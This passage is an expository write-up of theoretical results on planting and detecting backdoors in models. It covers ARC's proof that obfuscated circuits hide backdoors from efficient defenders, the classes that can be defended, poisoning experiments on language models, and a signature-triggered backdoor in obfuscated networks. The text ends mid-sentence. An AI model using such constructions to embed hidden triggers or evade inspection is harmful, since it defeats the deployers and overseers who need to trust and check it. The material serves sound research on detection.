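1. Replace the seeds at 0 and 1 with independent random strings. They were the two halves of G(K), and K appears nowhere else, so anyone who noticed the change could distinguish G's output from random bits.
2. Replace the seeds at 10 and 11 in the same way. They were the two halves of G applied to the seed at node 1, which is now a random string that the reader never sees.
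3. Replace the seeds at 100 and 101, which were the two halves of G applied to the seed at node 10.

All four strings are now random and independent. The same replacements also produce four independent random strings if the reader instead receives the punctured key with an unrelated random string as the fourth item. The true value at 101 is therefore computationally indistinguishable from a random one, even to a reader who has the punctured key. Each case takes three replacements, so six steps connect the two cases, or 2n steps for n-bit inputs.

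Proving that the tree construction is a PRF takes a longer chain of replacements. An algorithm that makes q queries reaches at most nq nodes below the root, so the proof needs at most about nq replacements. For a million queries to a function with 128-bit inputs, this is about 128 million replacements. Each one adds to the bound on the algorithm's advantage, so the generator must be correspondingly harder to break.

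### Changing one output of an obfuscated circuit

Waters and Sahai combine indistinguishability obfuscation with puncturable pseudorandom functions in a technique they call punctured programming, which removes a key element from a program without changing what the program does.

- P₀ contains the full key K and returns F_K(x) on every input x.
- P₁ contains the punctured key K{x*}, the point x* and the hard-coded value F_K(x*). It returns the hard-coded value at x* and uses the punctured key everywhere else.
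- P₂ is the same as P₁, except that its hard-coded value is a random string u.

P₀ and P₁ compute the same function. In the three-bit example, P₁ computes seven values from the seeds at 0, 11 and 100 and stores the eighth. Once the author has padded the circuits to the same size, no efficient reader can tell an obfuscation of P₀ from an obfuscation of P₁. This holds even if she knows x*, because iO covers any two equivalent circuits of the same size, including ones whose construction she knows.

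P₁ and P₂ usually differ at x*, so iO alone does not guarantee that their obfuscations are indistinguishable. But if an efficient algorithm B could tell them apart, one could use B to break the puncturable PRF. Given x*, the punctured key and a string v that is either F_K(x*) or random, one would build the circuit with v as its hard-coded value, obfuscate it and run B on the result. B receives an obfuscation of P₁ if v is F_K(x*) and of P₂ if v is random. Its output would therefore distinguish F_K(x*) from a random string, which the security of the puncturable PRF rules out. Christiano and colleagues note in their own use of this argument that this step relies on the obfuscator running in polynomial time.

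The move from P₀ to P₁ has to come first because it removes K from the circuit before the circuit's behaviour changes. If the author changed the value at x* while K was still in the circuit, a reader who extracted K could compute F_K(x*) and see that the circuit returned something else. The security of puncturing would not prevent this, because it applies only to readers without the full key.

The chain from P₀ through P₁ to P₂ is another hybrid argument that connects two circuits that behave differently at x*. A reader who knows x* can run her circuit on it but cannot tell whether the output is the one K would have given. Waters and Sahai use the technique to build public-key encryption, short signatures and other schemes from iO and one-way functions. Christiano and colleagues use it to plant a backdoor whose trigger is the punctured point.

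## Why polynomial-size circuits cannot be defended

Christiano and colleagues prove that if one-way functions and an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator exist, the class of polynomial-size Boolean circuits is not efficiently defendable. A class is efficiently defendable if there is a polynomial p such that, for every δ > 0 and every ε below 1/p(n, 1/δ), some detector runs in time polynomial in n and 1/δ and wins the game with probability at least 1 − δ. Without the limit on ε, only trivial classes would qualify, because by the statistical theorem even a defender with unlimited time loses too often when the two functions may disagree on too many inputs.

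The defender can insist on very rare backdoors, such as those affecting at most one input in n^100. The attacker can respond by changing the output on a single input out of 2^n, which is rarer than any polynomial limit when n is large. Under the two assumptions, Christiano and colleagues show that at ε = 2^-n, for every polynomial p, no efficient detector wins with probability 1/2 + 1/p(n). This rules out efficient defendability, which requires a detector whose probability of winning approaches 1 as n grows, because no efficient detector can keep winning even 51% of the time.

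### The attacker's strategy

In the statistical setting, the attacker limited the defender by giving the original function random outputs on a shattered set and then flipping one of them. Suppose the attacker could do this on the whole input space, with a truly random function f. Flipping its output at x* would produce another truly random function, independent of x*. Even a defender with unlimited computation and the complete table of outputs could only guess.

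The table would have 2^n entries, too many for a polynomial-size circuit. The attacker therefore replaces the random function with a puncturable PRF and hides the key with an obfuscator O.

1. The attacker makes D uniform over all n-bit strings and picks a random n-bit key K. Let C_K be the circuit that computes the PRF with key K and returns one bit. The original function is f = O(C_K).
2. The game draws the trigger x* from D.
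3. The attacker punctures K at x* to get K{x*} and computes the bit C_K(x*). It builds a circuit that compares its input with x*, returns the opposite bit if they match, and otherwise evaluates the PRF with the punctured key. It then obfuscates this circuit.

In symbols, the backdoored function is

f* = O(x ↦ C_{K{x*}}(x) if x ≠ x*, and 1 − C_K(x*) if x = x*).

The value 1 − C_K(x*) is stored in the circuit as a constant bit, so the circuit does not need K to compute it. The functions f and f* disagree only on x*, which has probability exactly 2^-n under the uniform distribution, so f* is always a valid backdoored function.

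For three-bit inputs and the trigger 101, the backdoored circuit would contain the seeds at nodes 0, 11 and 100 of the tree, plus one stored bit. Suppose C_K returns 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1 on the inputs 000 to 111. C_K returns 0 on 101, so the attacker stores a 1, and f* returns 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. Both lists look like eight coin tosses, with nothing unusual at 101.

This attacker runs in polynomial time and uses the same randomised procedure against all efficient detectors, although the rules would let it study the detector and compute for as long as it likes. The rules also require the attacker to choose a fixed f, whereas here f depends on a random key. Fixing a suitable key solves this, because a detector that wins 50.1% of games on average over the keys must win at most 50.1% for at least one key.

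### Reducing the game to a comparison of two pairs

Let a be the probability that the detector accepts (f, x), where x is a fresh random input, and let b be the probability that it accepts (f*, x*). The coin is fair, so the detector wins with probability

½a + ½(1 − b) = ½ + ½(a − b).

The defender therefore beats a coin toss by at most half its advantage in telling the two pairs apart. Christiano and colleagues use a hybrid argument to show that this advantage is negligible. The argument adds one circuit, f̃, which has the same design as f* but stores the correct bit, C_K(x*), instead of the flipped one.

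| Pair | Contents of the circuit before obfuscation | Output on the supplied input |
|---|---|---|
| (f, x) | Full key K | C_K(x) |
| (f, x*) | Full key K | C_K(x*) |
| (f̃, x*) | Punctured key, x* and the correct bit | C_K(x*) |
| (f*, x*) | Punctured key, x* and the flipped bit | 1 − C_K(x*) |

Under the rules, the detector also receives labelled random examples. The proof does not need to account for them, because a detector that has the circuit can generate as many uniform inputs as needed and label them itself.

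### From a random input to the trigger

The pairs (f, x) and (f, x*) have identical distributions, because the attacker chose f before the game drew x*, and both x and x* are uniform draws that do not depend on f. No detector can therefore tell the pairs apart, even with unlimited time. This step uses no cryptographic assumption.

The argument uses the rule that the trigger comes from D. If the attacker's triggers all began with 64 zeros, the defender could reject every such input without examining the circuit. A random input begins that way with probability 2^-64, so the defender would almost never raise a false alarm.

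### From the full key to the punctured key

In the next pair, f̃ replaces f, which is the move from P₀ to P₁ in punctured programming. The two circuits give the same output on all 2^n inputs, so iO hides the replacement if the circuits are the same size before the attacker obfuscates them.

Without padding, C_K and the punctured circuit would differ in size. In the tree construction with 128-bit inputs, C_K contains one seed, while the punctured circuit contains 128 and must also choose the right seed and compare the input with x*. If the obfuscated circuits also differed in size, a defender could tell them apart by counting gates. The attacker prevents this by adding idle gates to C_K until it is as large as the punctured circuit could be for any trigger. Christiano and colleagues leave this padding implicit. *Program Obfuscation II*, a set of lecture notes on proofs by puncturing, describes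 the same padding in its proof that iO is the best possible obfuscation.

The defender also knows x*, which is written into one circuit and absent from the other, so the definition of iO has to cover readers with such side information. In Waters and Sahai's version, an efficient sampler produces two equivalent circuits of equal size, together with a string called the state. A reader given the state and an obfuscation of one of the circuits must not be able to tell which circuit was obfuscated. In ARC's proof, the sampler picks K and x*, builds both circuits and passes on x* as the state. This step would still hold if the sampler passed on K too.

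If the attacker released its circuits without obfuscation, the defender would win by reading them. It would search for a gate pattern that compares the circuit's input with x′, which the defender has received, and would find this pattern in f* and f̃ but not in f.

### From the correct bit to the flipped one

The circuits f̃ and f* compute different functions, so the security of the punctured key has to hide the change, as it did when P₁ was replaced by P₂. But P₂ stores a random value, whereas f* always stores the wrong bit.

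Suppose a detector accepts (f̃, x*) with probability c and (f*, x*) with probability b. A PRF attacker can use this detector as before. She stores in the circuit a bit v that is either C_K(x*) or a fair coin toss, obfuscates the circuit, and gives it to the detector with x*.

- If v is C_K(x*), the detector receives f̃ and accepts with probability c.
- If v comes from a coin toss, it is correct half the time, so the detector accepts with probability ½c + ½b.

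The difference is ½(c − b). A detector with an advantage of 2% would therefore let her distinguish the PRF's missing value from a coin toss with an advantage of 1%. Because the puncturable PRF is secure, any such advantage is negligible, so the detector's must be too.

The theorem needs polynomial-time iO because she has to run the obfuscator herself. With the slow obfuscator that outputs the first equivalent circuit in a fixed list, her attack would take exponential time. The PRF is not secure against exponential-time attacks, so the argument would put no limit on the detector. The first circuit on the list that computes f* might even make the comparison with x* visible.

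*Program Obfuscation II* uses a definition in which the adversary names the point to puncture before the key is generated, but in the game the attacker picks K before it learns x*. This difference in order doesn't change the probabilities, because the game draws x* independently of K. If the attacker chose x* after examining K, the argument would need a stronger guarantee from the PRF.

An ordinary PRF would not be enough for this proof, because the detector holds a circuit that contains key material. The attacker could still skip the puncturing, so that the punctured key appears only in the proof, and release an obfuscated circuit that contains the full key and flips the output at x*. That circuit computes the same function as f*, so if the two circuits are the same size, iO makes their obfuscations indistinguishable.

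*Program Obfuscation II* gives a similar proof for a public-key encryption scheme by Waters and Sahai, in which an obfuscated program masks messages with PRF values. That proof moves the punctured point to one where the program almost certainly never evaluates the PRF on any input, so nobody can see the value there by running the program. ARC's attacker cannot hide the value this way, because the defender receives x* and can run the circuit on it, but the backdoor stays undetected because a wrong bit looks just as plausible as a right one.

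### Adding up the steps

Let μ₁ be the largest advantage that an efficient reader can have against the obfuscator, and μ₂ the largest advantage against the punctured PRF. The first step contributes nothing, the change of key contributes at most μ₁, and the flipped bit contributes at most 2μ₂. An efficient detector therefore wins with probability at most

½ + ½(μ₁ + 2μ₂).

Both advantages are negligible, so the detector's edge over a coin toss is negligible too.

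The theorem also rules out detecting this backdoor by inspecting the circuit without a suspect input, because a defender in the game could use the same method and ignore the input. Kalavasis and colleagues prove a separate theorem about detection without an input, using a different backdoor in an obfuscated circuit.

An efficient defender also cannot extract the trigger x* from f*. Suppose some efficient procedure could find x* from f* with probability 1%. The defender could run it on the circuit it was given and reject whenever the output matched the supplied input. This would catch 1% of triggers and almost never reject an honest pair, since a random x matches the output with probability 2^-n. The defender's advantage would be about 1%, which contradicts the theorem. Because a punctured key on its own would reveal the missing point, the obfuscation has to hide the trigger as well as the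 key.

### A defender with unlimited time

The barrier is purely computational. Suppose that n = 128 and that every circuit in the class has a description of at most a million bits. The class then contains about 2^1,000,000 functions at most. To shatter d inputs it needs at least 2^d functions, so its VC dimension is at most about 10^6. With ε = 2^-128, or about 2.9 × 10^-39, the voting defence wins with probability at least

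1 − 15 × 10^6 × 2^-128 ≈ 1 − 4.4 × 10^-32.

To reach that figure, the defender would need about 7 × 10^37 labelled inputs for every vote, but it can do very well with far fewer. Suppose it makes a single prediction from a billion random inputs, which it can label by running the circuit. The probability of a wrong prediction from clean labels is then at most 10^6/10^9, or 0.1%, and the chance that the sample includes x* is about 3 × 10^-30. The defender therefore wins at least about 99.9% of the time.

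So the defender can get enough data, but the prediction method takes exponential time to process it. No learning algorithm can avoid this here, because an efficient algorithm that predicted the PRF's value at a new random point noticeably better than chance would distinguish the PRF from a truly random function. The theorem also excludes defences that analyse the circuit's gates instead of learning from its outputs. Christiano and colleagues note that earlier research on adversarial examples, which are inputs edited to make a model err, also found cases where defence is statistically possible but computationally hard.

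A more direct option for an unlimited defender who knew the attacker's method would be to try all 2^128 keys, look for one whose function matches the given circuit on all inputs or all but one, and compare that function with the circuit at x′. This works unless two keys give almost identical functions. A defender who was told K could skip the search, as ARC points out.

### What the theorem covers

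A class is not defendable if the attacker can find one distribution and one original function in it that defeat the detector, even if the rest of the class is easy to defend. The theorem therefore does not prove that backdoors in every neural network are undetectable. Suppose the bank's original model approves everyone above some income cut-off, and the bank knows that it has this form. The bank can estimate the cut-off from the delivered model's decisions on random applications, then flag any application where the model's decision contradicts this estimate, however well the firm has obfuscated the code.

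The impossibility for one class extends to any class that contains it, because a detector for the larger class would also work for the smaller one. Neural networks can simulate Boolean circuits, so the theorem applies to the class of all polynomial-size networks. It does not extend to smaller classes, and polynomial-size decision trees, for example, can be defended efficiently when inputs are uniform. The networks that ordinary training produces from real data may also form a much narrower class than all networks.

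The original function in the proof also does nothing useful. It is a PRF, so as a loan model it would approve about half of all applicants with no visible relation to their income or debts, and the bank's accuracy test would expose it immediately. This unpredictability matters to the proof because a bank that could predict the original model's decisions could use its predictions to detect triggers. Suppose a simple credit score, which the bank can learn from the model's outputs, reproduces 90% of the original model's decisions. The bank could accept only when the delivered model agrees with the score, and it would then accept 90% of honest pairs. Because the backdoor flips the original decision at a trigger, the delivered model would disagree with the score at about 90% of random triggers, and the bank would reject them.

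An attacker who wants to keep every efficient defender from doing much better than chance therefore needs an original function whose outputs no efficient algorithm can predict from examples much better than by guessing. Few people would buy a model that answered a single yes-or-no question so unpredictably. However, the bank's 90% would be of limited use in practice. The game presents a trigger half the time, whereas a real bank may see one trigger among millions of applications, and this method would flag a tenth of its honest customers. A backdoor can still be a serious problem in a model that is far from pseudorandom, but this theorem does not establish how hard it would be to detect.

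The honest and backdoored functions in the game are both obfuscated circuits. The theorem does not imply that f* resembles a model released without obfuscation, and a bank could refuse any model that looked scrambled. The honest networks of Kalavasis and colleagues must also contain obfuscated circuits. Bogdanov and colleagues raise a similar concern about them and consider such models more contrived than the ones in their own results.

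The backdoor in the proof changes the output on only one random input, whereas the firm in the loan story can doctor any application. Christiano and colleagues mention that a key can be punctured at a set of points. A similar argument might therefore allow more triggers, though their theorem does not need them.

The result is also asymptotic, so it gives no value of n at which the backdoor becomes safe from detection. For a particular size such as n = 128, the proof converts a fast detector into a fast attack on either the obfuscator or the PRF. The attacker's protection therefore depends on how well the actual obfuscator and PRF resist such attacks at that size.

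*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), a paper on backdoors in modern classifiers, observes that the 2022 work by Goldwasser and colleagues did not settle whether general models can have backdoors that are undetectable to a defender with white-box access. ARC's theorem does not settle this for ordinarily trained models either, because its attacker chooses both the original function and the form in which the defender receives it. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like their construction. They find it much more plausible that a trained network could be obfuscated in an informal sense, since researchers are still working out how such networks compute their answers.

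## Function classes that can be defended efficiently

The attacker in the impossibility proof needs a function class large enough to contain obfuscated pseudorandom functions. In smaller classes, an efficient defender can often win the same game. Christiano and colleagues prove that such a defender exists for every class that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples, and for some that no efficient algorithm can learn.

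### Efficient PAC learning

The standard definition of learning from examples is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. A learner receives random inputs from a distribution D, together with the labels that an unknown function f from the class F gives them. It also receives two numbers below 1/2, an error parameter α and a confidence parameter β. From these it must produce a hypothesis h, a polynomial-time program that predicts f's label on any input. The class F is efficiently PAC learnable if a single algorithm achieves

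Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ α, with probability at least 1 − β,

for every D and every f in F, in time polynomial in n, 1/α and 1/β. The error α makes the hypothesis "approximately" correct, and β allows for the occasional unrepresentative sample. The hypothesis does not have to belong to F.

Loan models that approve everyone above some income cut-off are easy to learn. The learner sets its own cut-off at the lowest approved income in the sample, so it errs only on applicants between the true cut-off and its own. These applicants can make up more than a share α of all applicants only if all m examples missed them, which has probability at most (1 − α)^m. About 460 examples are enough for an error of at most 1% with 99% confidence.

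### From learning to defence

The voting defence is slow only because its prediction algorithm takes exponential time. If the function class is efficiently PAC learnable, the defender can use the efficient learner instead and keep the rest of the method unchanged.

To win with probability 1 − δ, the defender sets both α and β to δ/12. A prediction at a random input is wrong only if the learner fails or a good hypothesis errs on that input, so it is wrong with probability at most α + β = δ/6. The earlier bound on the defender's probability of losing is then 3(α + β) + ½e^(−r/200), where r is the number of votes. The first term is δ/2, and the second is below δ/2 when r exceeds 200 ln(1/δ).

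Each sample must also be small enough that the chance it contains an input on which f and f* disagree is at most 1/5. The learner needs only polynomially many examples, so this holds whenever ε is below one over a suitable polynomial. The definition of efficient defendability allows this limit on ε.

With the income cut-off and a target of 99%, α and β are 1/1,200. The learner needs about 8,500 examples per vote and the defender needs 922 votes. The guarantee covers any backdoor that changes at most one decision in about 42,500.

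The defender only runs the delivered model, so obfuscating its code makes no difference. The backdoored function f* can lie outside the learnable class, since the proof requires only that the original function f belong to the class and that f* rarely differ from f.

A backdoor can therefore escape this defence only where the defender cannot efficiently predict the original function's answer from samples. Any class that no efficient defender can protect must also be impossible to learn efficiently. Even in a class that is hard to learn, though, a particular model may be easy to predict. A bank that doesn't know whether its model's class is learnable can still train a second model on the delivered model's answers, then test how well the second model predicts those answers on fresh applications.

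Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, finds a related link between planting a backdoor and learning it. His attacker can plant the backdoor only through the labels of poisoned training examples, not by writing the model directly. A rule called the verifier decides which inputs are triggers. If training succeeds, the model responds to triggers and ignores other inputs, so the training procedure has learned the verifier from labelled examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and get an equally accurate copy of the verifier. An attacker therefore can't plant a backdoor this way if no efficient algorithm can learn its verifier.

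Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two verifiers of the same form with secret keys. When the key was a single secret position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together. When recovering the key required solving a lattice problem that cryptographers believe to be hard, both stayed at chance. The defender in this argument needs labelled examples of triggers, which a bank may not have until after an attack. Kaneko notes that the argument does not apply to the attacker in ARC's theorem, who chooses the function directly.

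### Defence without learning

A class can be efficiently defendable without being efficiently learnable. Christiano and colleagues' first example uses a random oracle, an idealised table that assigns an independent fair coin toss to every bit string and that everyone can consult. For each n-bit key K, the function f_K maps an input x to the table's entry for K followed by x. This gives 2^n functions, no two of which use the same entry.

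Any two of these functions will probably disagree on about half of all inputs. For n = 10, there are 1,024 functions on 1,024 inputs. By Hoeffding's inequality, a given pair disagrees on a quarter of the inputs or fewer with probability at most e^(−128). There are 523,776 pairs, but the chance that even one of them is that similar is still below 10^(−49). An attacker who starts from one function and must use uniform inputs therefore has no valid backdoored function to switch to. Christiano and colleagues show that choosing another distribution doesn't help the attacker either when n is large enough and ε is small enough, so the defender wins by accepting everything.

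The proof that the class is unlearnable works by counting hypotheses. There are fewer than 2^(1.5^n) hypotheses that an algorithm could write down in 1.5^n steps. Any fixed hypothesis has an error of 25% or less with probability at most e^(−2^(n−3)), so for large n almost certainly none of them has an error that low. This count covers only hypotheses fixed independently of the oracle's coin tosses. A hypothesis that consulted the oracle with the right key would make no errors, but the learner would first have to find that key among 2^n candidates.

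A random table fixed in advance could replace the oracle, but it would have 2^(2n) entries, so nobody could evaluate the functions efficiently. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that a pseudorandom function could replace the table. If they are right and one-way functions exist, this would give an efficiently computable example that needs no oracle.

PRF security concerns a randomly chosen key and doesn't prevent two particular keys from giving almost the same function. For instance, one could extend the key of any PRF with a random point z and flip the output at z. The result is still a PRF, because an efficient algorithm would almost never query z. But two keys that differ only in z give functions that disagree on just two inputs, so the attacker again has a valid move.

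In the oracle class the defence is trivial because the attacker has no valid move. Christiano and colleagues therefore extend the class so that a valid move always exists. Each function in the new class has a key K, a special point p and a bit y. It returns y at p and f_K(x) at every other input x. Given a trigger x*, the attacker keeps the key, sets p to x* and sets y to the opposite of the original function's output at x*. The new function differs from the original on at most two inputs, x* and the original's special point.

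The defender now reads p from the function's description and rejects x′ if it equals p. An honest random input matches p with probability 2^-n, so false alarms are negligible. The class remains unlearnable. Obfuscation cannot hide the special point because the attacker must state p openly for the function to belong to the class.

### Decision trees and the depth of a leaf

Decision trees are a more natural example. A decision tree over n-bit inputs tests one bit at each internal node and goes left if the bit is 0 and right if it is 1. At a leaf, it returns the bit written there. The size of the tree is its number of leaves.

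Christiano and colleagues know of no efficient algorithm that learns polynomial-size decision trees from uniformly random examples alone. Efficient algorithms do exist for learners that can also obtain labels for inputs they choose. A defender can produce those labels by running the tree it has, so it could defend this class by learning. But a much faster method needs no examples and takes about as long as evaluating the tree once. The defender follows x′ to its leaf, counts the different bits tested on the way (the depth), and rejects x′ if the depth is too large.

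Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves, the inputs are uniform and ε is 2^-40. A random input reaches a particular leaf at depth k with probability 2^-k, because each of the k bits must have the right value. All the leaves at depth 20 or more together therefore receive at most

1,000 × 2^-20 ≈ 0.1%

of random inputs. A defender who rejects at depth 20 or more almost never rejects an honest pair.

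Now let the trigger x* reach a leaf at depth k in the original tree and a leaf at depth k* in the backdoored tree. These leaves hold opposite answers, since the trees disagree on x*. Any other input that has the same values as x* on the bits tested along both paths reaches the same two leaves, so the trees disagree on it too. There are at most k + k* such bits, and a random input matches x* on all of them with probability at least 2^-(k + k*). The trees may disagree on at most 2^-40 of all inputs, which means that

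k + k* ≥ 40.

The game draws the trigger at random after the attacker has fixed f, so k is 19 or less with probability at least 99.9%. In that case k* is at least 21 and the defender rejects. The attacker cannot avoid this, because a tree that changes its answer on very few inputs has to test many bits to identify them. For example, a tree needs a path of 128 tests to recognise a 128-bit password.

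For trees with at most s leaves, the defender rejects if 2^(−depth) ≤ δ/s, and wins with probability at least 1 − δ whenever ε < δ²/s². With 1,000 leaves and δ = 1%, the defender rejects at depth 17 or more and can handle backdoors that affect fewer than one input in 10 billion. If the defender need not be fast, the statistical theorem guarantees a 99% chance of winning against backdoors several hundred times as common, because there are fewer than 2^10,000 trees with 1,000 leaves on 128-bit inputs, so their VC dimension is below 10,000.

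As with the indicator functions, the defence would fail if the attacker knew x* from the start, because the attacker could choose an original tree in which x* reaches a deep leaf and a backdoored tree in which it reaches a shallow one.

The proof also relies on uniform inputs, or at least independent bits, to bound how often an input reaches both leaves. Suppose the first two bits of an application are almost always equal. Half of all applications may start with 0 and half may have 1 as their second bit, but hardly any have both. Two shallow leaves can then overlap only on very rare inputs. Real loan data contain many such correlations, for example between income and the amount requested. Christiano and colleagues suspect that similar methods would work for other functions that are constant over large regions of the input space, perhaps even when the distribution is not uniform, but they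 have not proved it.

### Mechanistic defence and Read's formula

Christiano and colleagues call a defence mechanistic if it exploits the way the function computes its answer on x′. The depth test is mechanistic because it runs the tree only on x′ and looks at the path to the answer. The check for a special point also examines the function's structure. Voting, by contrast, uses the function only to label inputs. ARC is particularly interested in mechanistic defences because one might detect the part of a deceptively aligned model that determines whether the model is still in training. A later section discusses attempts to do this for trained models using explanations.

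Boolean formulas, which are circuits in which each gate's output feeds into at most one other gate, are an obvious next candidate. The defender could evaluate the formula on x′, record the pair of bits that arrives at each gate, and reject if some gate receives a pair it would hardly ever receive on a random input.

This would catch a crudely written backdoor. Let the original formula be x_n AND x_(n−1), and let the attacker add a second way to obtain a 1:

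(x_n AND x_(n−1)) OR (x_1 AND x_2 AND … AND x_(n−1)).

The new formula differs from the original only on the input 11…10, where every bit except the last is 1. On that input, the long AND outputs 1 to the final OR gate. It does this on only one in 2^(n−1) random inputs.

Thomas Read found an equivalent formula that defeats the test. For four bits, with juxtaposition for AND and ∨ for OR, it is

((x_1 ∨ x_4x_2)x_2 ∨ x_4x_3)x_3.

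Multiplying out the brackets gives x_1x_2x_3 ∨ x_4x_3, which is the crude version again. On the trigger 1110, the innermost bracket is 1 because x_1 is 1. The next AND outputs 1 because x_2 is also 1, so the second OR outputs 1, and the last AND outputs 1 because x_3 is 1. The formula returns 1 where the original returns 0.

The n-bit versions repeat the same steps. However large n is, every gate receives each of its four possible input pairs with probability at least 1/8 on a random input, so no single gate receives an unusual pair on the trigger. On ordinary inputs, the 1s that travel along the chain nearly always come from x_n being 1. On the trigger, x_n is 0 and a 1 travels all the way from x_1, but no single gate's inputs are enough to distinguish the two cases.

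A defender who looked at two neighbouring gates together would expose this particular backdoor. On the trigger, the last OR gate receives a 1 from the chain and a 0 from x_nx_(n−1), while the AND gate after it receives two 1s. These two events occur together only if x_n is 0 and all the other bits are 1, which has probability 2^-n. But a cleverer formula might spread the evidence over more gates. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a defender might first rewrite the formula in a more revealing form, though they give no general method.

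### The open question about formulas

Polynomial-size formulas compute the same functions as polynomial-size circuits of logarithmic depth, in which the longest path from an input to the output has at most c·log₂ n gates for some constant c. Copying every shared gate as often as needed turns such a circuit into a formula. The number of branches at most doubles at each level, so the formula has at most n^c leaves, which is polynomial in n.

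Christiano and colleagues ask whether this class is efficiently defendable under reasonable assumptions about computational hardness. They credit Kearns and Valiant with showing that the class is not efficiently PAC learnable if discrete cube roots are hard to compute, so in that case a defence cannot rely on efficient learning. The cube-root problem is to recover x from x³ mod N, where N is a product of two large primes. For example, 7³ = 343 leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 55, so 7 is the cube root of 13 modulo 55. Such roots are easy to compute from the factors of N, which here are 5 and 11, but for large N nobody knows an efficient method that works without the factors.

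This makes the cube-root function hard to learn. Anyone can produce a correctly labelled example without knowing the factors of N, by picking a random x and cubing it modulo N. An efficient algorithm that learned the function from such examples could therefore compute cube roots without the factors. A shallow circuit with information about the factors built in can compute the function, provided that its input also includes certain precomputed powers.

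The impossibility theorem also leaves open whether formulas are efficiently defendable. The definition of iO limits the size of the obfuscated circuit but not its depth, so the attacker's circuits may be too deep to count as formulas. If formulas are efficiently defendable, they will be the first natural class known to be defendable but not learnable, assuming that cube roots are hard to compute. Otherwise, an attacker can defeat every efficient defender using much simpler functions than the theorem now requires.

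Nobody appears to have answered the question by October 2026. Related results concern different games. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows how to remove backdoors for certain kinds of data, including data whose true labels are close to a shallow decision tree. Its attacker chooses the input but not the true labels, and its defender only has to give answers that are accurate on average and that the backdoor cannot influence. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) also lets the attacker choose inputs, and proves that a defence exists for every task of bounded VC dimension. Neither result shows that formulas are defendable in ARC's game. Even for backdoor removal, Alam and Saalmann's MIT lecture notes, *Backdoors in ML* (2026), list what mathematical structure a defence needs as an open problem.

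## Backdoors in obfuscated neural networks and language models

ARC's attacker defeats every efficient defender, but only with a model that has no practical use, because its original function is pseudorandom. Kalavasis and colleagues plant a backdoor in a useful model, such as a loan model that a firm has trained properly on real data for a bank. The bank receives every weight and still can't tell that the backdoor is there. Like ARC's theorem, the result assumes that one-way functions and iO exist. It also assumes that honest firms obfuscate their models before releasing them, so much of its practical importance depends on whether they would.

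### The honest obfuscated pipeline

In static detection, the bank has to distinguish a backdoored model from an honest one, so the theorem needs a definition of what an honest firm delivers. Kalavasis and colleagues use what they call the honest obfuscated pipeline, in which the firm trains a network with any data and algorithm it likes, obfuscates it and hands over the result.

An indistinguishability obfuscator works on circuits, so the firm converts its network into a Boolean circuit, obfuscates the circuit, and converts the result back into a network.

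The original network takes n numbers between 0 and 1 and returns a number between 0 and 1. In the loan model, the inputs are the fields of the application, rescaled to this range, and the output is a score. The bank approves any application that scores above 1/2. The network must be L-Lipschitz for some constant L, which means that if no input changes by more than δ, the score changes by at most Lδ.

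The conversion to a circuit keeps the first k binary digits of each input. The circuit therefore receives nk bits, performs the network's arithmetic on them, and returns the score in binary. Cutting an input off after k digits changes it by less than 2^-k, so the score changes by at most L/2^k. With L = 100 and k = 52, this bound is about 2 × 10^-14.

The conversion back is harder because a network of ReLU units computes a continuous function, and no continuous function can exactly reproduce a jump, such as that of a number's first binary digit from 0 to 1 at 1/2. Kalavasis and colleagues adapt a method from research on the complexity of gradient descent. Their network replaces each jump with a steep ramp, which gives a wrong digit only when the input is very close to the jump. It then evaluates the circuit at 2n + 1 points, the input and 2n copies with all coordinates shifted up by the same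 tiny amount, and returns the median result.

The shifts are so small that each of the n coordinates can bring at most one of these points too close to a jump. The network therefore extracts the digits of at least n + 1 points correctly. These are a majority, so the median lies between two correctly computed scores, which differ very little because the original network was L-Lipschitz. Together, the errors from both conversions change the score by at most 7L/2^k, or about 1.6 × 10^-13 in the example.

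### The dishonest firm's extra step

A dishonest firm follows the same procedure but changes the circuit just before obfuscating it. It treats the first k′ digits of each number as the content of the application, w. The remaining digits have room for a seed s and a signature σ. The firm picks a random secret seed s* and a pair of signature keys. It also needs a length-doubling pseudorandom generator G, like the one in the tree construction, and it computes v = G(s*). The new circuit is

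C_v(w, s, σ) = Ĉ(w) if G(s) = v and σ is a valid signature on w, and C(w, s, σ) otherwise.

Here C is the original circuit, and Ĉ computes whatever the firm wants on triggers. For the loan model, Ĉ can always return the same high score. The circuit contains v and the public verification key, but not s* or the signing key.

To doctor an application, the firm signs w and writes s* and the signature into the trailing binary digits. Suppose the seed has 128 bits, the signature has 512, and the application has 20 numerical fields. The firm then needs 32 trailing digits from each field. If it leaves the first 20 digits unchanged, no field changes by more than 2^-20 of its range, or about one part in a million. If the requested amount can be up to a million dollars, it changes by less than a dollar. But the bank's software would have to accept amounts specified to less than a billionth of a dollar,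 which no ordinary loan form does.

The conversion back to a network assumes that neighbouring inputs have similar scores, and the backdoored circuit violates this assumption. Changing one digit of a doctored application can invalidate the signature, and the score then drops from the firm's chosen value to the original one. The proof in Kalavasis and colleagues applies the conversion bound to this circuit anyway. The attack still works because every number in a doctored application has exactly k digits, and the 2n shifted copies all begin with those same digits. The network reads all the copies correctly, and the median of their scores is the firm's chosen value.

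### Why inspecting the network does not help

The circuits C and C_v give different answers on triggers, so iO alone does not make their obfuscations indistinguishable. The proof introduces a third circuit, C_r, identical to C_v except that it stores a random string r instead of v.

G maps λ-bit seeds to 2λ-bit strings, so it can produce at most 2^λ of the 2^(2λ) possible strings. With three-bit seeds, for example, it can produce at most 8 of the 64 six-bit strings. A random 2λ-bit string is therefore an output of G with probability at most 2^-λ, which is 2^-128 for 128-bit seeds. If r is not an output of G, no input can pass the check G(s) = r, so C_r computes exactly the same function as C.

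The proof compares the obfuscated circuits in two steps.

1. Replace C with C_r. Except with probability 2^-λ, the two circuits compute the same function, so iO hides the replacement.
2. Replace C_r with C_v. Only the stored string changes, from a random one to an output of G. Anyone with a detector that noticed this could break the generator, by building the circuit around a string of unknown origin, obfuscating it and running the detector.

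If μ₁ is the largest advantage that an efficient reader can have against the obfuscator, and μ₂ the largest advantage against the generator, an efficient detector's advantage is at most

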